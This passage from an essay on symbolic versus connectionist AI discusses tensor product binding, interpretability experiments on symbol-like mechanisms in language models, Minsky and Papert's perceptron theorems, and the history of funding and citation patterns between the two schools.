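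On learning, they opposed a tradition of "explicit rule formulation", whose programs compare cases and write down generalisations. They wanted to find weights that let a network act "as though it knew the rules". In his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, Hinton drew a broader contrast between a logic-inspired approach, which takes reasoning with symbols as the essence of intelligence and leaves learning for later, and a biologically inspired approach, which starts from learning the strengths of connections and leaves reasoning for later. On this account, the disagreement is partly about which to study first, and a connectionist can accept that reasoning matters and still expect it to grow out of learning.

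### Data, opacity and brains

In 2021 Yoshua Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, three leading figures in deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), described its remaining weaknesses. It needed far more labelled examples or trials than people do, and its systems coped less well than people when conditions changed. It did best at perception, and its use for tasks that require a deliberate series of steps had only just begun. This last point is now the most outdated, because developers train language models to reason step by step in text.

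Critics still object that networks need too much data. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person experiences 10 to 100 million words of language, while a large language model is trained on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. Models trained on a human-sized amount are much less impressive. They attribute the gap to inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some solutions to others. Babies seem to be born with useful ones, such as a tendency to track objects. Networks can acquire biases through meta-learning, which is training on many small learning tasks, and can then learn a simple formal language from a few examples. This answers the claim that networks cannot learn quickly, but it doesn't explain how children do, because the networks' biases come from tasks that researchers generated with symbolic systems. The need for so much data is a much stronger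 objection to networks as theories of the mind than as a way to build intelligent machines.

A related difficulty is that large networks are hard to interpret. Hinton could interpret the family-tree network because it had six units to inspect. Even then, he conceded that scientists would not normally accept a theory made of a very large number of statistical "laws" whose predictions took heavy computation to work out. Griffiths and colleagues hold that a network that matches human behaviour has no theoretical value until someone can interpret it. Researchers can, however, alter a network's internal activity and observe the effect, which is seldom practical with people.

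Back-propagation lets networks learn a great deal, but Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that it was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Hinton explained that it uses every connection backwards, unlike anything known to happen in the brain, and that it needs someone to supply the correct output. Hebb's rule is more plausible, because each connection needs only the activity at its two ends, but it learns too little. In its simple form, it can reliably learn several associations together only if the patterns are uncorrelated. Connectionists in 1986 defended back-propagation as proof that gradual adjustment of weights can produce useful representations, and as a reason to look for a way that brains might do it. McClelland and colleagues added that they were never mainly attracted by the likeness to neurons, since they wanted to explain psychology.

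### Explaining or predicting

Whether connectionists still want that is disputed. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) divide the school at about 2010, when fast graphics chips made large networks practical for many scientists. They argue that classical connectionists built models to explore what their ideas implied. These researchers asked whether connectionist principles could give rise to human-like abilities, and they did not treat a good fit to data as proof that a model was the true explanation. Modern connectionists, in Guest and Martin's account, aim for prediction. The paper quotes one researcher who holds that understanding a phenomenon means, first of all, being able to predict all the explainable variation in the data.

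They are concerned with networks as scientific models of the mind and brain, not with applications such as unlocking phones. But they point out that the science now also involves industry money and proprietary models, which create conflicts of interest.

The distinction between models that explain and models that predict shows why the evidence for connectionism is hard to combine, though a date and a few quotations cannot sort every researcher into one of two camps. Griffiths and colleagues, for example, still asked for models that explain in 2025. Hinton's family-tree network predicted no measurements of people, but it supported the claim that concepts can arise from learning because Hinton could inspect the network and identify the concepts it had learned. A large model that accurately predicts brain recordings may be a better tool but weaker evidence for connectionism if nobody can say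 which of its properties produce the match.

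## The view that networks can carry symbols inside them

Someone who holds that a network may carry symbols in its activity can accept much of the case for symbols and much of the case for learning networks. McCulloch and Pitts proposed an early form of this view in 1943. They treated each impulse as a proposition and the wiring as logical relations among propositions, so a net was supposed to be both neural and logical. But a cell in such a net has no inner structure. When an "and" cell fires, its impulse does not contain the two impulses that caused it, and nothing in the net works like a word, which can appear in many sentences.

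Later versions of the view were attempts to supply that structure. They differ on how a symbolic description of a system relates to a network description of it.

### Three ways to combine the descriptions

Suppose a network reliably turns "Ann saw Bill" into "Bill was seen by Ann". The short rule "exchange the names and change the verb" describes this behaviour. The three versions differ over how the rule relates to what happens inside the network.

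For Fodor and Pylyshyn, the rule would be the real account of how the system thinks, and the network would only implement it, as transistors implement a word processor. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore never denied that networks could behave systematically. If people think with symbols and a network can implement a symbol system, the network can behave as systematically as people do. The implementation need not resemble the theory, since Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a plain list is probably the most efficient way to implement their four-sentence language.

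Smolensky wanted networks to do more than implement symbolic programs. In Smolensky (1990), *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, he warned that a network which did only that might run faster and survive hardware faults better, but would be "just as brittle". He thought that the information in a mind often has a useful symbolic description, while the processes that work on it are continuous and follow symbolic rules only approximately. He compared this with physics, where particles come in separate species but the mathematical spaces that describe their states are continuous. On his view, the network has patterns that correspond to Ann, Bill and their roles, and the rule predicts most but not all of what happens to them, because the network applies many soft constraints at once instead of carrying out the rule step by step.

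Some connectionists thought nobody needed to work out such patterns, since a network with a good learning method would find its own. Smolensky replied that the learning methods of 1990 were too weak for this, which is no longer true. His second reply, which still holds, was that even if a network did learn to represent sentences, someone would have to explain how it did so, and that researchers had not managed to explain even much simpler networks just by observing them.

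Griffiths and colleagues combine the descriptions using the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis. Marr's example was bird flight. One explanation uses aerodynamics to show why wings produce lift, and another describes how feathers, muscles and bones work together. For a mind, the *computational* level concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations and processes that approximate that solution, and the *implementation* level concerns their physical form.

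Griffiths and colleagues put symbols at the computational level and networks at the algorithmic level. On this view, the rule about Ann and Bill states which answer is correct, but may have no counterpart inside the system that gives the answer. They warn that people who see behaviour consistent with logic are tempted to assume that something inside is applying rules of inference, when the system might instead be closely approximating the answers that logic prescribes. Fodor and Pylyshyn would keep symbols at the algorithmic level and place networks one level lower, so the two proposals conflict even though both make room for symbols and networks.

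The levels proposal is difficult to apply because someone has to say which problem the system is solving. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, observe that we seem to know the problem for a language model, because developers specify it as the training objective, but we cannot predict the model's abilities from it. The objective of predicting the next token includes nothing about logic or grammar. Griffiths and colleagues can answer that the text, code and mathematics in the training data come from symbolic systems, so a network can predict them well only by approximating those systems. That answer is reasonable, but it does not explain how the approximation works, which they accept is important. If researchers found that networks produce their behaviour by implementing symbolic systems, symbols would again be part of the explanation at the algorithmic level.

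### Binding names to roles with arithmetic

Smolensky's paper showed how patterns of activity could represent who saw whom. The simplest method, adding a pattern for Ann to a pattern for Bill, can't distinguish "Ann saw Bill" from "Bill saw Ann". If Ann is (1, 2) and Bill is (3, 1), where the numbers are the activities of two units, the sum is (4, 3) in both cases.

Smolensky gave each role a pattern too, and bound a filler to a role by multiplying every activity in one pattern by every activity in the other. The result is the *tensor product* of the two patterns. For example, the seer role could be (1, 1) and the seen role (1, −1). Two filler units and two role units need four binding units, one for each pair of filler and role units. The network represents a whole sentence by adding the products.

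| Binding unit | Ann as seer | Bill as seen | "Ann saw Bill" | "Bill saw Ann" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filler unit 1, role unit 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 | 4 |
| filler unit 1, role unit 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × −1 = −3 | −2 | 2 |
| filler unit 2, role unit 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| filler unit 2, role unit 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × −1 = −1 | 1 | −1 |

The sentences now have different vectors, (4, −2, 3, 1) and (4, 2, 3, −1). The activities that involve role unit 1 are still the sum of Ann and Bill, so they are the same for both sentences. Those that involve role unit 2 have opposite signs in the two sentences, and this difference encodes who saw whom.

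We can find the seer in "Ann saw Bill" by multiplying each filler unit's two binding activities by the corresponding numbers in the seer's pattern, adding the products, and dividing by 2 to correct for the length of the role vectors. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is Ann. The pattern for the seen gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is Bill. Bill's contribution cancels in the calculation for the seer because the two role vectors are at right angles.

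If the role vectors overlap, retrieving one filler also returns part of another. Suppose the vector for the seen were (1, 0) instead. The same procedure for the seer would return (2.5, 2.5), which is Ann plus half of Bill. A different set of multipliers can still recover Ann exactly, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. But two role units allow only two such roles, so adding a third, such as the place, makes some interference unavoidable. Smolensky saw this as an advantage because a network of fixed size could hold ever larger structures, with accuracy falling gradually rather than suddenly.

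He also identified a limit that extra units cannot remove. The vector for "Ann saw Bill" plus the vector for "Carol saw Dan" equals the vector for "Ann saw Dan" plus the vector for "Carol saw Bill", because both sums contain the same four bindings. A memory that stores sentences only by adding their vectors therefore cannot preserve which names belonged to the same sentence.

Nested sentences are possible, because a whole sentence can fill a role in another, as in "Eve knows that Ann saw Bill". They are expensive, though. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, one level of binding takes 1,000 units and a second level takes 10,000. Later methods, known as vector symbolic algebras, keep every vector the same length. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, describe a version that the researcher Tony Plate introduced, in which binding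 folds all the products back into a vector as long as the originals. A small dog becomes

SIZE ⊛ SMALL + SPECIES ⊛ DOG

where ⊛ stands for this compressed binding. Binding the whole with the inverse of SIZE gives SMALL plus some noise. The system then compares the noisy result with a library of known vectors and replaces it with the closest match. The method works best with long vectors, because two long random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles.

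### Are the parts really there?

Smolensky offered the tensor product partly as an answer to the systematicity argument. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity: Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work*. Their main objection is that a sentence's constituents do not physically exist in the network. Anyone who writes "Ann saw Bill" on a page also writes "Ann", but the network's four binding units have the activities 4, −2, 3 and 1, and Ann's pattern (1, 2) does not occur among them. They argue that only the sum exists and that only something that exists can cause anything, so the constituents belong to the theorist's description of the network and cannot explain its behaviour.

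Adding one unit to the network answers this. If the new unit is connected to the first two binding units with a weight of ½ each, its activity is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the first number in Ann's pattern. If Carol replaces Bill as the person seen, the activity stays at 1 whatever Carol's pattern is, but if she replaces Ann as the seer, it changes to the first number in Carol's pattern. The unit's activity depends only on who did the seeing, so the seer makes a causal difference even though no separate patch of activity stands for her. Goodale and Mascarenhas's remark about lists also makes the demand for physically separate parts harder to defend. If a list of unstructured items can implement a symbolic language, a vector from which every part is recoverable should be able to do so too.

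Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that a theory of the mind has to show why systematicity necessarily follows from its principles. Smolensky's network can represent both sentences because he chose to bind every filler to every role in the same way. Somebody else could build a network that binds Ann to both roles and Bill to only one. This objection is harder to answer, at least for a network designed by hand.

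Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argued that structure could not be what mainly divided the two sides, because connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* concludes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the networks offered as counterexamples, including Smolensky's, do not refute their conclusion. Several more such networks appeared in the following years, but *On being systematically connectionist* reports that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that any of them explained systematicity without symbols. The lack of concessions is weak evidence against the networks, because the two sides had never agreed on what would count as success.

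A network that learned its bindings in training, rather than having a designer choose them, would partly answer the objection about laws. Until recently, nobody could look for such bindings in a network that also used language well.

### Variables in a language model

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in a text and revises these vectors layer by layer. Its *attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with vectors called keys at the same and earlier positions. It then copies in an average of vectors called values, weighted most heavily toward the positions whose keys best match the query.

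Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined what the heads do when a model has to work out a rule. Each problem had two complete examples and an unfinished one, all made from randomly chosen tokens so that associations learned from ordinary text were no help. In "ka mo ka, ti lu ti, be do", the pattern is ABA and the next token should be "be". If the examples had followed ABB, it would be "do". Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with about 70 billion weights, was right 95 per cent of the time.

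Yang and colleagues proposed that the model works in three stages:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the tokens within an example. The second "ka" matches the first, so the heads mark its position with a vector for A. The vector is supposed to be the same whichever tokens the example uses.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each complete example and predict that the next item is an A.
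3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the item in the unfinished example that plays the part of A, and copy its token, "be".

In the last stage, A acts as a pointer, because it leads to a token stored at another position. Programs use variables in the same way.

To test the proposal, Yang and colleagues transplanted activity from one prompt to another. They chose pairs like this one:

| | Prompt 1 (ABA) | Prompt 2 (ABB) |
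|---|---|---|
| Complete examples | ka mo ka, ti lu ti | mo ka ka, lu ti ti |
| Unfinished example | be do | do be |
| Correct answer | be | be |

The complete examples in both prompts end with the same tokens, "ka" and "ti", and both prompts have the same answer. Yang and colleagues copied the output of some heads from prompt 2 into prompt 1. If those heads carry the answer, the model's answer should not change. If they carry the variable B, the model should apply it to "be do" and answer "do", which is wrong for both original prompts. Transplants at the first two stages pushed the model towards "do". For the retrieval heads, the researchers used prompts with the same rule but different answers, and the transplant carried over the answer token.

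Yang and colleagues measured a head's effect by how far the transplant moved the model's preference. If "be" leads "do" by 4 points before the transplant and "do" leads by 1 point afterwards, the effect is 5. A head can therefore have a significant effect without changing the answer by itself. They also disabled the heads with the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of the model's heads to get the same result.

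The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head grouped mostly by variable but also retained some information about the particular tokens. A decoder trained to read the rule from one set of tokens was still more than 98 per cent accurate on entirely different tokens, so part of the activity does represent the rule independently of its content. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model more likely carries out their three stages approximately than exactly. They suggested that this might explain why an argument's content affects how well language models reason, as it does with people.

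They found all three kinds of head in every model they tested from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The older GPT-2 models did badly at the task and had no robust abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared when models solved analogies between letter strings and between words, but heads that mattered for one kind of word analogy often did not matter for another. The models thus seem to use the same strategy with different heads for different tasks, which is less general than the symbol processor that Newell and Simon had in mind.

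Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that the three stages are present and working before a model can do the task well. When the model had seen only one example, transplanting activity between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent. More examples therefore seem to strengthen a mechanism that training has already built.

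### Learning a shortcut instead

A network can perform well without a symbol-like mechanism. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task, with one complete example per prompt, and varied the training data.

In their test, they averaged the network's activity at the last item of the complete example, separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They then subtracted the ABA average from the network's activity on a new ABA prompt and added the ABB average, leaving the prompt's tokens unchanged. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the answer required by the opposite rule.

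In one experiment, some tokens appeared in training only as A and others only as B. When every token was restricted this way, a network could succeed by learning which tokens had which role. Its accuracy on new problems of the same kind was nearly perfect, but the flip rate fell to almost zero, from 98 per cent with unbiased training data. Li and Webb then exchanged the roles of the tokens. After fully biased training, networks with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed this test because the associations they had learned now led to the wrong answers, while networks with much larger vocabularies passed.

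The size of the vocabulary mattered even without any bias:

| Training data | Flip rate when accuracy first reached 95 per cent |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more, 2 rules | close to 100% |

So a network can solve new problems of a familiar kind by a statistical shortcut. When Li and Webb kept training the small-vocabulary networks far beyond this point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. These results count against a claim in the later version of Yang and colleagues' paper that networks can acquire such reasoning abilities "only by developing their own form of symbol processing". They also suggest that GPT-2's failure was not due to its design. Li and Webb used the design of the smallest GPT-2 model, and a network with this design developed abstraction heads when trained on suitable data. It did not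 develop the other two kinds of head, and it used a different operation to apply the rule to the unfinished example.

Attention was also unnecessary, since a plain layered network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not the transformer's design, is the main cause of symbol-like mechanisms. This conclusion is a little too broad, because even the plain network received each token in its own block of input units and used the same code for a token wherever it appeared. Symbolists can object to Hinton's family-tree network on the same grounds. Smolensky considered such fixed slots unnatural in a connectionist model.

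Binding also emerged when Li and Webb gave networks sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", to which the answer is "tall". Earlier research had found that language models solve such problems by adding one identifying vector to both "Alice" and "friendly" and a different one to both "Bob" and "tall". The query "Bob" leads to his identifier, and the identifier leads to "tall". Li and Webb's networks learned representations of this kind, although the flip rate again fell, from 100 to 44 per cent, when the training data were biased. Adding identifiers is simpler than using a tensor product, which multiplies vectors. It works because each word keeps its own position.

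Networks can also follow longer chains of bindings. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a transformer trained on short programs with lines such as "a = 5", "b = a" and "c = b", and asked for the value of a variable such as c. By the third and final phase of training, it handled chains of every length in the data and ignored irrelevant lines, regardless of where the answer appeared in the program. To trace the steps, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain, recorded the resulting activity, and inserted parts of that activity into the original run. If a part carries the value along the chain, inserting it makes the model output the new number.

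### What a transplant can establish

Researchers call this last method an interchange intervention. *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for such research, states when it counts as evidence. The researcher first proposes an algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network. If changing a variable in the algorithm and exchanging the matching part of the network lead to the same output, that is one piece of evidence for the proposal. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the part affects the output as the algorithm predicts.

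It shows this only for the inputs tested. Griffiths and colleagues describe a well-known mechanism for completing sentences such as "John and Mary went shopping, and John handed a drink to ...", where the missing word is "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. The mechanism fails after small changes in syntax that would not confuse a human reader, but some of its components also appear in mechanisms for other tasks and languages, so a narrow mechanism can have widely useful parts.

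A successful transplant may also have more than one explanation. In the task with patterns ABA and ABB, the last item of an example is an A exactly when the rule is ABA. A vector for "this item is an A" would therefore have the same effect in every transplant as a vector for "the rule here is ABA", but only the first is a variable as Marcus and the symbolic school use the term. Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce *function vectors*, which represent a whole task, such as "give the opposite of this word". They take this to mean that function vectors can carry out symbolic operations, but the heads could equally be carrying a label for the task. Researchers could test this by moving the vector for B from one rule to a different rule and checking whether it still works as B.

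Whether such a vector counts as a symbol depends partly on what a symbol must do. The vector stands for a role, stays much the same across many fillers and points to a stored item, which is more than any single cell did in the 1943 nets. Newell and Simon also required symbols to combine into expressions, which the experiments with two patterns do not test. Following a chain of variables comes closer to testing this, but the programs were of limited size.

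### Findings that would separate the views

Fodor and Pylyshyn's view leads to the strictest prediction. If a network implements a symbol system, its internal vectors for Ann and Bill should be interchangeable in every task, including tasks it was not trained on. Its mistakes should come from limited memory or damage, and should not depend on which names fill the roles. Yang and colleagues found traces of particular tokens, but these are only weak evidence against an exact implementation, because a later stage might not use them. Errors that depended on those traces would be stronger evidence.

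Smolensky's view predicts errors of that kind. The network should sometimes confuse two roles or two fillers whose vectors overlap, and more often the more they overlap. In the worked example, overlapping roles turned Ann into Ann plus half of Bill. Researchers can measure the overlap in a trained network and predict which names it will mix up. If those predictions held, the symbolic rule would be a good approximation and the vectors would explain the exceptions.

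The levels view would get its strongest support if networks that followed the same rule equally well had little in common inside, and no part that could be swapped as if it were a symbol. Li and Webb's shortcut networks are a small example, since they gave the same answers on familiar problems as networks with a high flip rate. But the shortcut failed when the tokens changed roles, so it approximated the rule only within limits. A stronger case would be a network that passed the reversed test and similar tests without any symbol-like mechanism. Griffiths and colleagues expect current networks to fall somewhere between fully implementing symbols and not using them at all, and where a model falls may well vary by task.

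## Why each school rose and fell: proof, rivalry or computers

Researchers were choosing between the two schools long before anyone could look for symbols inside a trained network. Symbolic AI dominated from the mid-1960s, interest in neural networks revived after 1986, and neural networks became dominant after 2012. This history is much better evidence of which school was right if proofs and experiments caused the changes than if money or the available computers did.

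### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and around 1960 they argued repeatedly about perceptrons at conferences. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, tells the story from documents and interviews with many of the people involved. In 1963 Papert, a mathematician, came to MIT, where he and Minsky set out to establish what perceptrons could not do. They published their results in 1969 in the book *Perceptrons*.

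The simplest limit was already well known. A single McCulloch-Pitts cell cannot compute "exactly one of p and q", and neither can a threshold unit with adjustable weights, even if some are negative. Suppose such a unit fires when w1·p + w2·q reaches a threshold θ:

1. It must stay silent when p and q are both 0, so θ is above 0.
2. It must fire for p alone and for q alone, so w1 and w2 are each at least θ.
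3. Then w1 + w2 is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when p and q are both 1.

A layer of cells between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. Rosenblatt's association units, with their fixed connections, formed such a layer. If each unit can take input from every point of the retina (the grid of inputs), a large enough perceptron can make any classification. Minsky and Papert thought such machines were interesting only if each association unit did something simple with a small part of the picture. They defined the *order* of a perceptron as the largest number of points from which any one association unit takes input, and asked what order various tasks require.

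One task was parity, or telling whether the number of lit points is odd. With two points, this is "exactly one of p and q". Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point on the retina. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, so averaging a working perceptron's weights over every rearrangement of the points gives another working perceptron, whose total depends only on the number m of lit points. If no unit is connected to more than k points, this total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. On a retina of n points, the total must cross the threshold each time m goes up by one, or n times in all. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n.

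The other task was to tell whether the lit points form a single piece, a property called connectedness. The order this task requires grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units must take input from many hundreds of points.

Minsky and Papert also considered units that each cover only a small circle of the image. Three long horizontal bars, one above another, show why a perceptron built from these units cannot always tell whether a figure is connected. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one, and the bars are too long for any unit to cover both ends. The perceptron outputs "connected" if its total is above 0. Moving the left link from the top bar to the bottom one changes the total by a, and moving the right link the same way changes it by b. Because no unit covers both links, moving both changes the total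 by a + b.

| Left link joins middle bar to | Right link joins middle bar to | One piece? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | top | no | s, which must be 0 or less |
| bottom | top | yes | s + a, which must be above 0 |
| top | bottom | yes | s + b, which must be above 0 |
| bottom | bottom | no | s + a + b, which must be 0 or less |

The two middle totals must both be above 0, so their sum, 2s + a + b, must be too. Since s is 0 or less, s + a + b is at least as large as that sum, so the last row is impossible. This is the same argument as for "exactly one of", with the two links in place of p and q.

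Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary serial program can easily tell whether a picture has an even number of dots or whether a figure is connected, using very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an even number of dots, and the cover of Minsky and Papert's book showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that were almost impossible to tell apart by eye. The reply is reasonable if a perceptron is meant to model what people see at a glance. But people can also count dots one by one or trace a line with a finger, and a perceptron of this kind could not work in steps.

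None of these theorems covers a network with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert gave only their "intuitive judgement that the extension" to such networks "is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for these networks.

### Who had already stopped

According to the standard story, Rosenblatt oversold the perceptron, Minsky and Papert's book exposed it, and research on networks more or less ended until the 1980s. There was certainly some overselling. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine's successors to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious of their existence. The demonstration behind the report was a simulation that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right. Minsky himself told a version of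 the story in 1981, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those".

Olazaran found that the dates contradict this account. A review published in 1961 had already used the "exactly one of" function to show the limits of a single-layer network, and had noted that nobody knew a general way to train the layers in between. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier connections and how to separate a figure from its background, which is closely related to connectedness.

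Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford built a learning machine called the Madaline. They "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general way to train more than one layer, Widrow told Olazaran. Around 1965 the group turned to antennas that learn to ignore a jamming signal, which used the same learning rule and worked very well. Other engineers later used the rule in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow considered the limits proved in the 1969 book "pretty much irrelevant", because his group had already been working on more complicated networks.

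A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran into the same problem with its machine, Minos, and its funding ran out in 1966. The group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it LISP and began work on Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions with symbols. Charles Rosen, who led the effort to fund Shakey, recalled needing up to two years to persuade the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

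Rosenblatt kept working at Cornell on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, until he died in a boating accident in 1971. He could not get the money for large machines, though people who knew him disagreed about how much he had. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Richard O'Brien, head of biology at Cornell, said at a memorial event that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research funded from the 1970 budget to have direct military relevance. The accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither man blamed the book for Rosenblatt's funding problems.

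These dates make the book a less likely cause of the researchers' leaving, but its authors may still have had some influence. Minsky had been making many of the same arguments in public since the late 1950s, and he had been a consultant to the SRI group. Even so, both Widrow and the SRI researchers said a main reason they left was that they had failed to train networks with several layers.

### How a narrow result became a general verdict

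By 1969, few people remained to answer the book *Perceptrons*, and many readers took it as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran attributes this "official" reading to the growth of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own funding and figures of authority.

His thesis describes how that institution worked. ARPA supplied about three quarters of US funding for AI in the decade from 1964, and concentrated it on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. Those centres also had the best access to computers. The most important early anthology of AI research, published in 1963, left out papers on neural networks because its editors considered their progress "barely discernible". According to *Between the Booms*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, neural networks had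 disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s. When Newell and Simon argued in 1976 that symbols had no serious rival, they were partly describing the result of these funding and editorial decisions.

Olazaran goes further and argues that Minsky and Papert's criticism was not intrinsically more compelling than the defence of networks. That is true of their guess about multilayer networks, but not of their theorems, which anyone can check. His argument also fits poorly with his own interviews, in which people who believed in networks describe repeatedly failing to train them.

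In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert retold the dispute as a fairy tale. Two sister sciences competed for the favour of Lord DARPA, and the jealous one sent two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill Snow White, the science of neural networks. They brought back a pig's heart instead of hers, meaning that their book, *Perceptrons*, had shown only the limits of networks with one layer. Papert admitted to "some hostility" and to annoyance that funding was going to what he considered misleading applications. But he blamed the wider misreading of the book on AI researchers' habit of looking for one universal mechanism, and said that more than half of it was about what perceptrons can do.

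Papert was writing after networks had revived, when a milder account suited him. In 1981 the writer Jeremy Bernstein, who had interviewed Minsky, wrote that Minsky and Papert had set out to "kill the perceptron", or at least to establish its limits. Papert's main technical point does not depend on his motives. A network in the 1986 volumes *Parallel Distributed Processing* needed 2,232 training cycles to learn "exactly one of", and Papert warned that nobody had shown such methods would still work on problems of realistic size.

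### Two returns, in 1986 and 2012

Widrow and the SRI group had lacked a practical way to train networks with several layers. Back-propagation gave researchers one in 1986. One early demonstration, NETtalk, learned to pronounce English text. After training on 1,024 words, it was 95 per cent accurate on them and 78 per cent accurate on a further passage from the same speaker. NETtalk took a summer to develop, while a commercial program with hand-written rules did better but had taken years.

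Interest in neural networks grew quickly, as Olazaran documents. About 60 people attended one of the first meetings on the subject in 1985, and 1,500 attended a conference in San Diego two years later. When a speaker at a 1986 meeting remarked that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, Widrow, whom nobody had recognised, raised his hand. DARPA was more cautious. It received a proposal for $390 million over eight years and approved $33 million over 28 months. One of the programme's goals was to compare networks with conventional methods, including symbolic AI.

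Despite this return, neural networks remained marginal in AI until the 2010s. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999, as the market for expert systems collapsed, but Communications of the ACM describes a varied field after that. Judea Pearl's work on reasoning with probabilities was especially influential. The textbook that became standard after 1995 gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters. Networks still had successes, such as reading the digits on bank cheques from 1996.

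The second return of neural networks was more sudden. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes a computer-vision researcher who recalled a conference in October 2012, where competitors presented programs for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, using a benchmark of 1.2 million labelled pictures. As he remembered it, the best rivals had error rates of about 27 per cent, and a network from Hinton's group had 17 per cent. Many rivals relied on image features that researchers had spent years designing by hand. When someone asked LeCun whether the winning network differed fundamentally from those he had invented in the 1980s, he said they were exactly the same.

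LeCun is broadly right that the winners had scaled up an old approach, using far more data and fast graphics chips. But his answer leaves out the new algorithms and kinds of network that groups in Toronto, New York, Montreal and Lugano had developed in the meantime.

### Two communities in the citations

Cardon and colleagues also measured the rivalry using the Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and identified the 100 authors these publications cite most. They linked authors whom publications regularly cite together, then ran an algorithm to look for tightly connected groups.

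It found two groups. One contains McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, along with critics of symbolic AI such as the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. The other centres on Rumelhart, Hinton and LeCun. The schools therefore differed in whom they read as well as in what they believed. But the second group also includes Vladimir Vapnik and Leo Breiman, who are best known for learning methods that do not use neural networks, so the division may be between learning from data and writing knowledge by hand.

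To build a timeline, Cardon and colleagues searched for publications using terms typical of each school, such as "expert system" and "theorem prover" for symbolic AI and "perceptron" and "deep learning" for connectionist AI. They found 65,522 symbolic and 106,278 connectionist publications. *Neurons spike back*, the English version of their paper, explains that they then compared how many publications of each kind were cited in each period, allowing for the growth of science as a whole. Connectionist work led at first, symbolic work led from the early 1960s, and connectionist work was clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

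That last date is well before 2012, when networks were still marginal within AI. It is probably so early because the searches covered every discipline, so an engineer who used a small network to control a machine counted as much as an AI researcher. The choice of terms also affects the results, since "minimax", which counted as symbolic, is a common word in statistics too. The timeline is a good record of academic attention, but it cannot show why attention moved.

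### Luck with machines and the growth of computing

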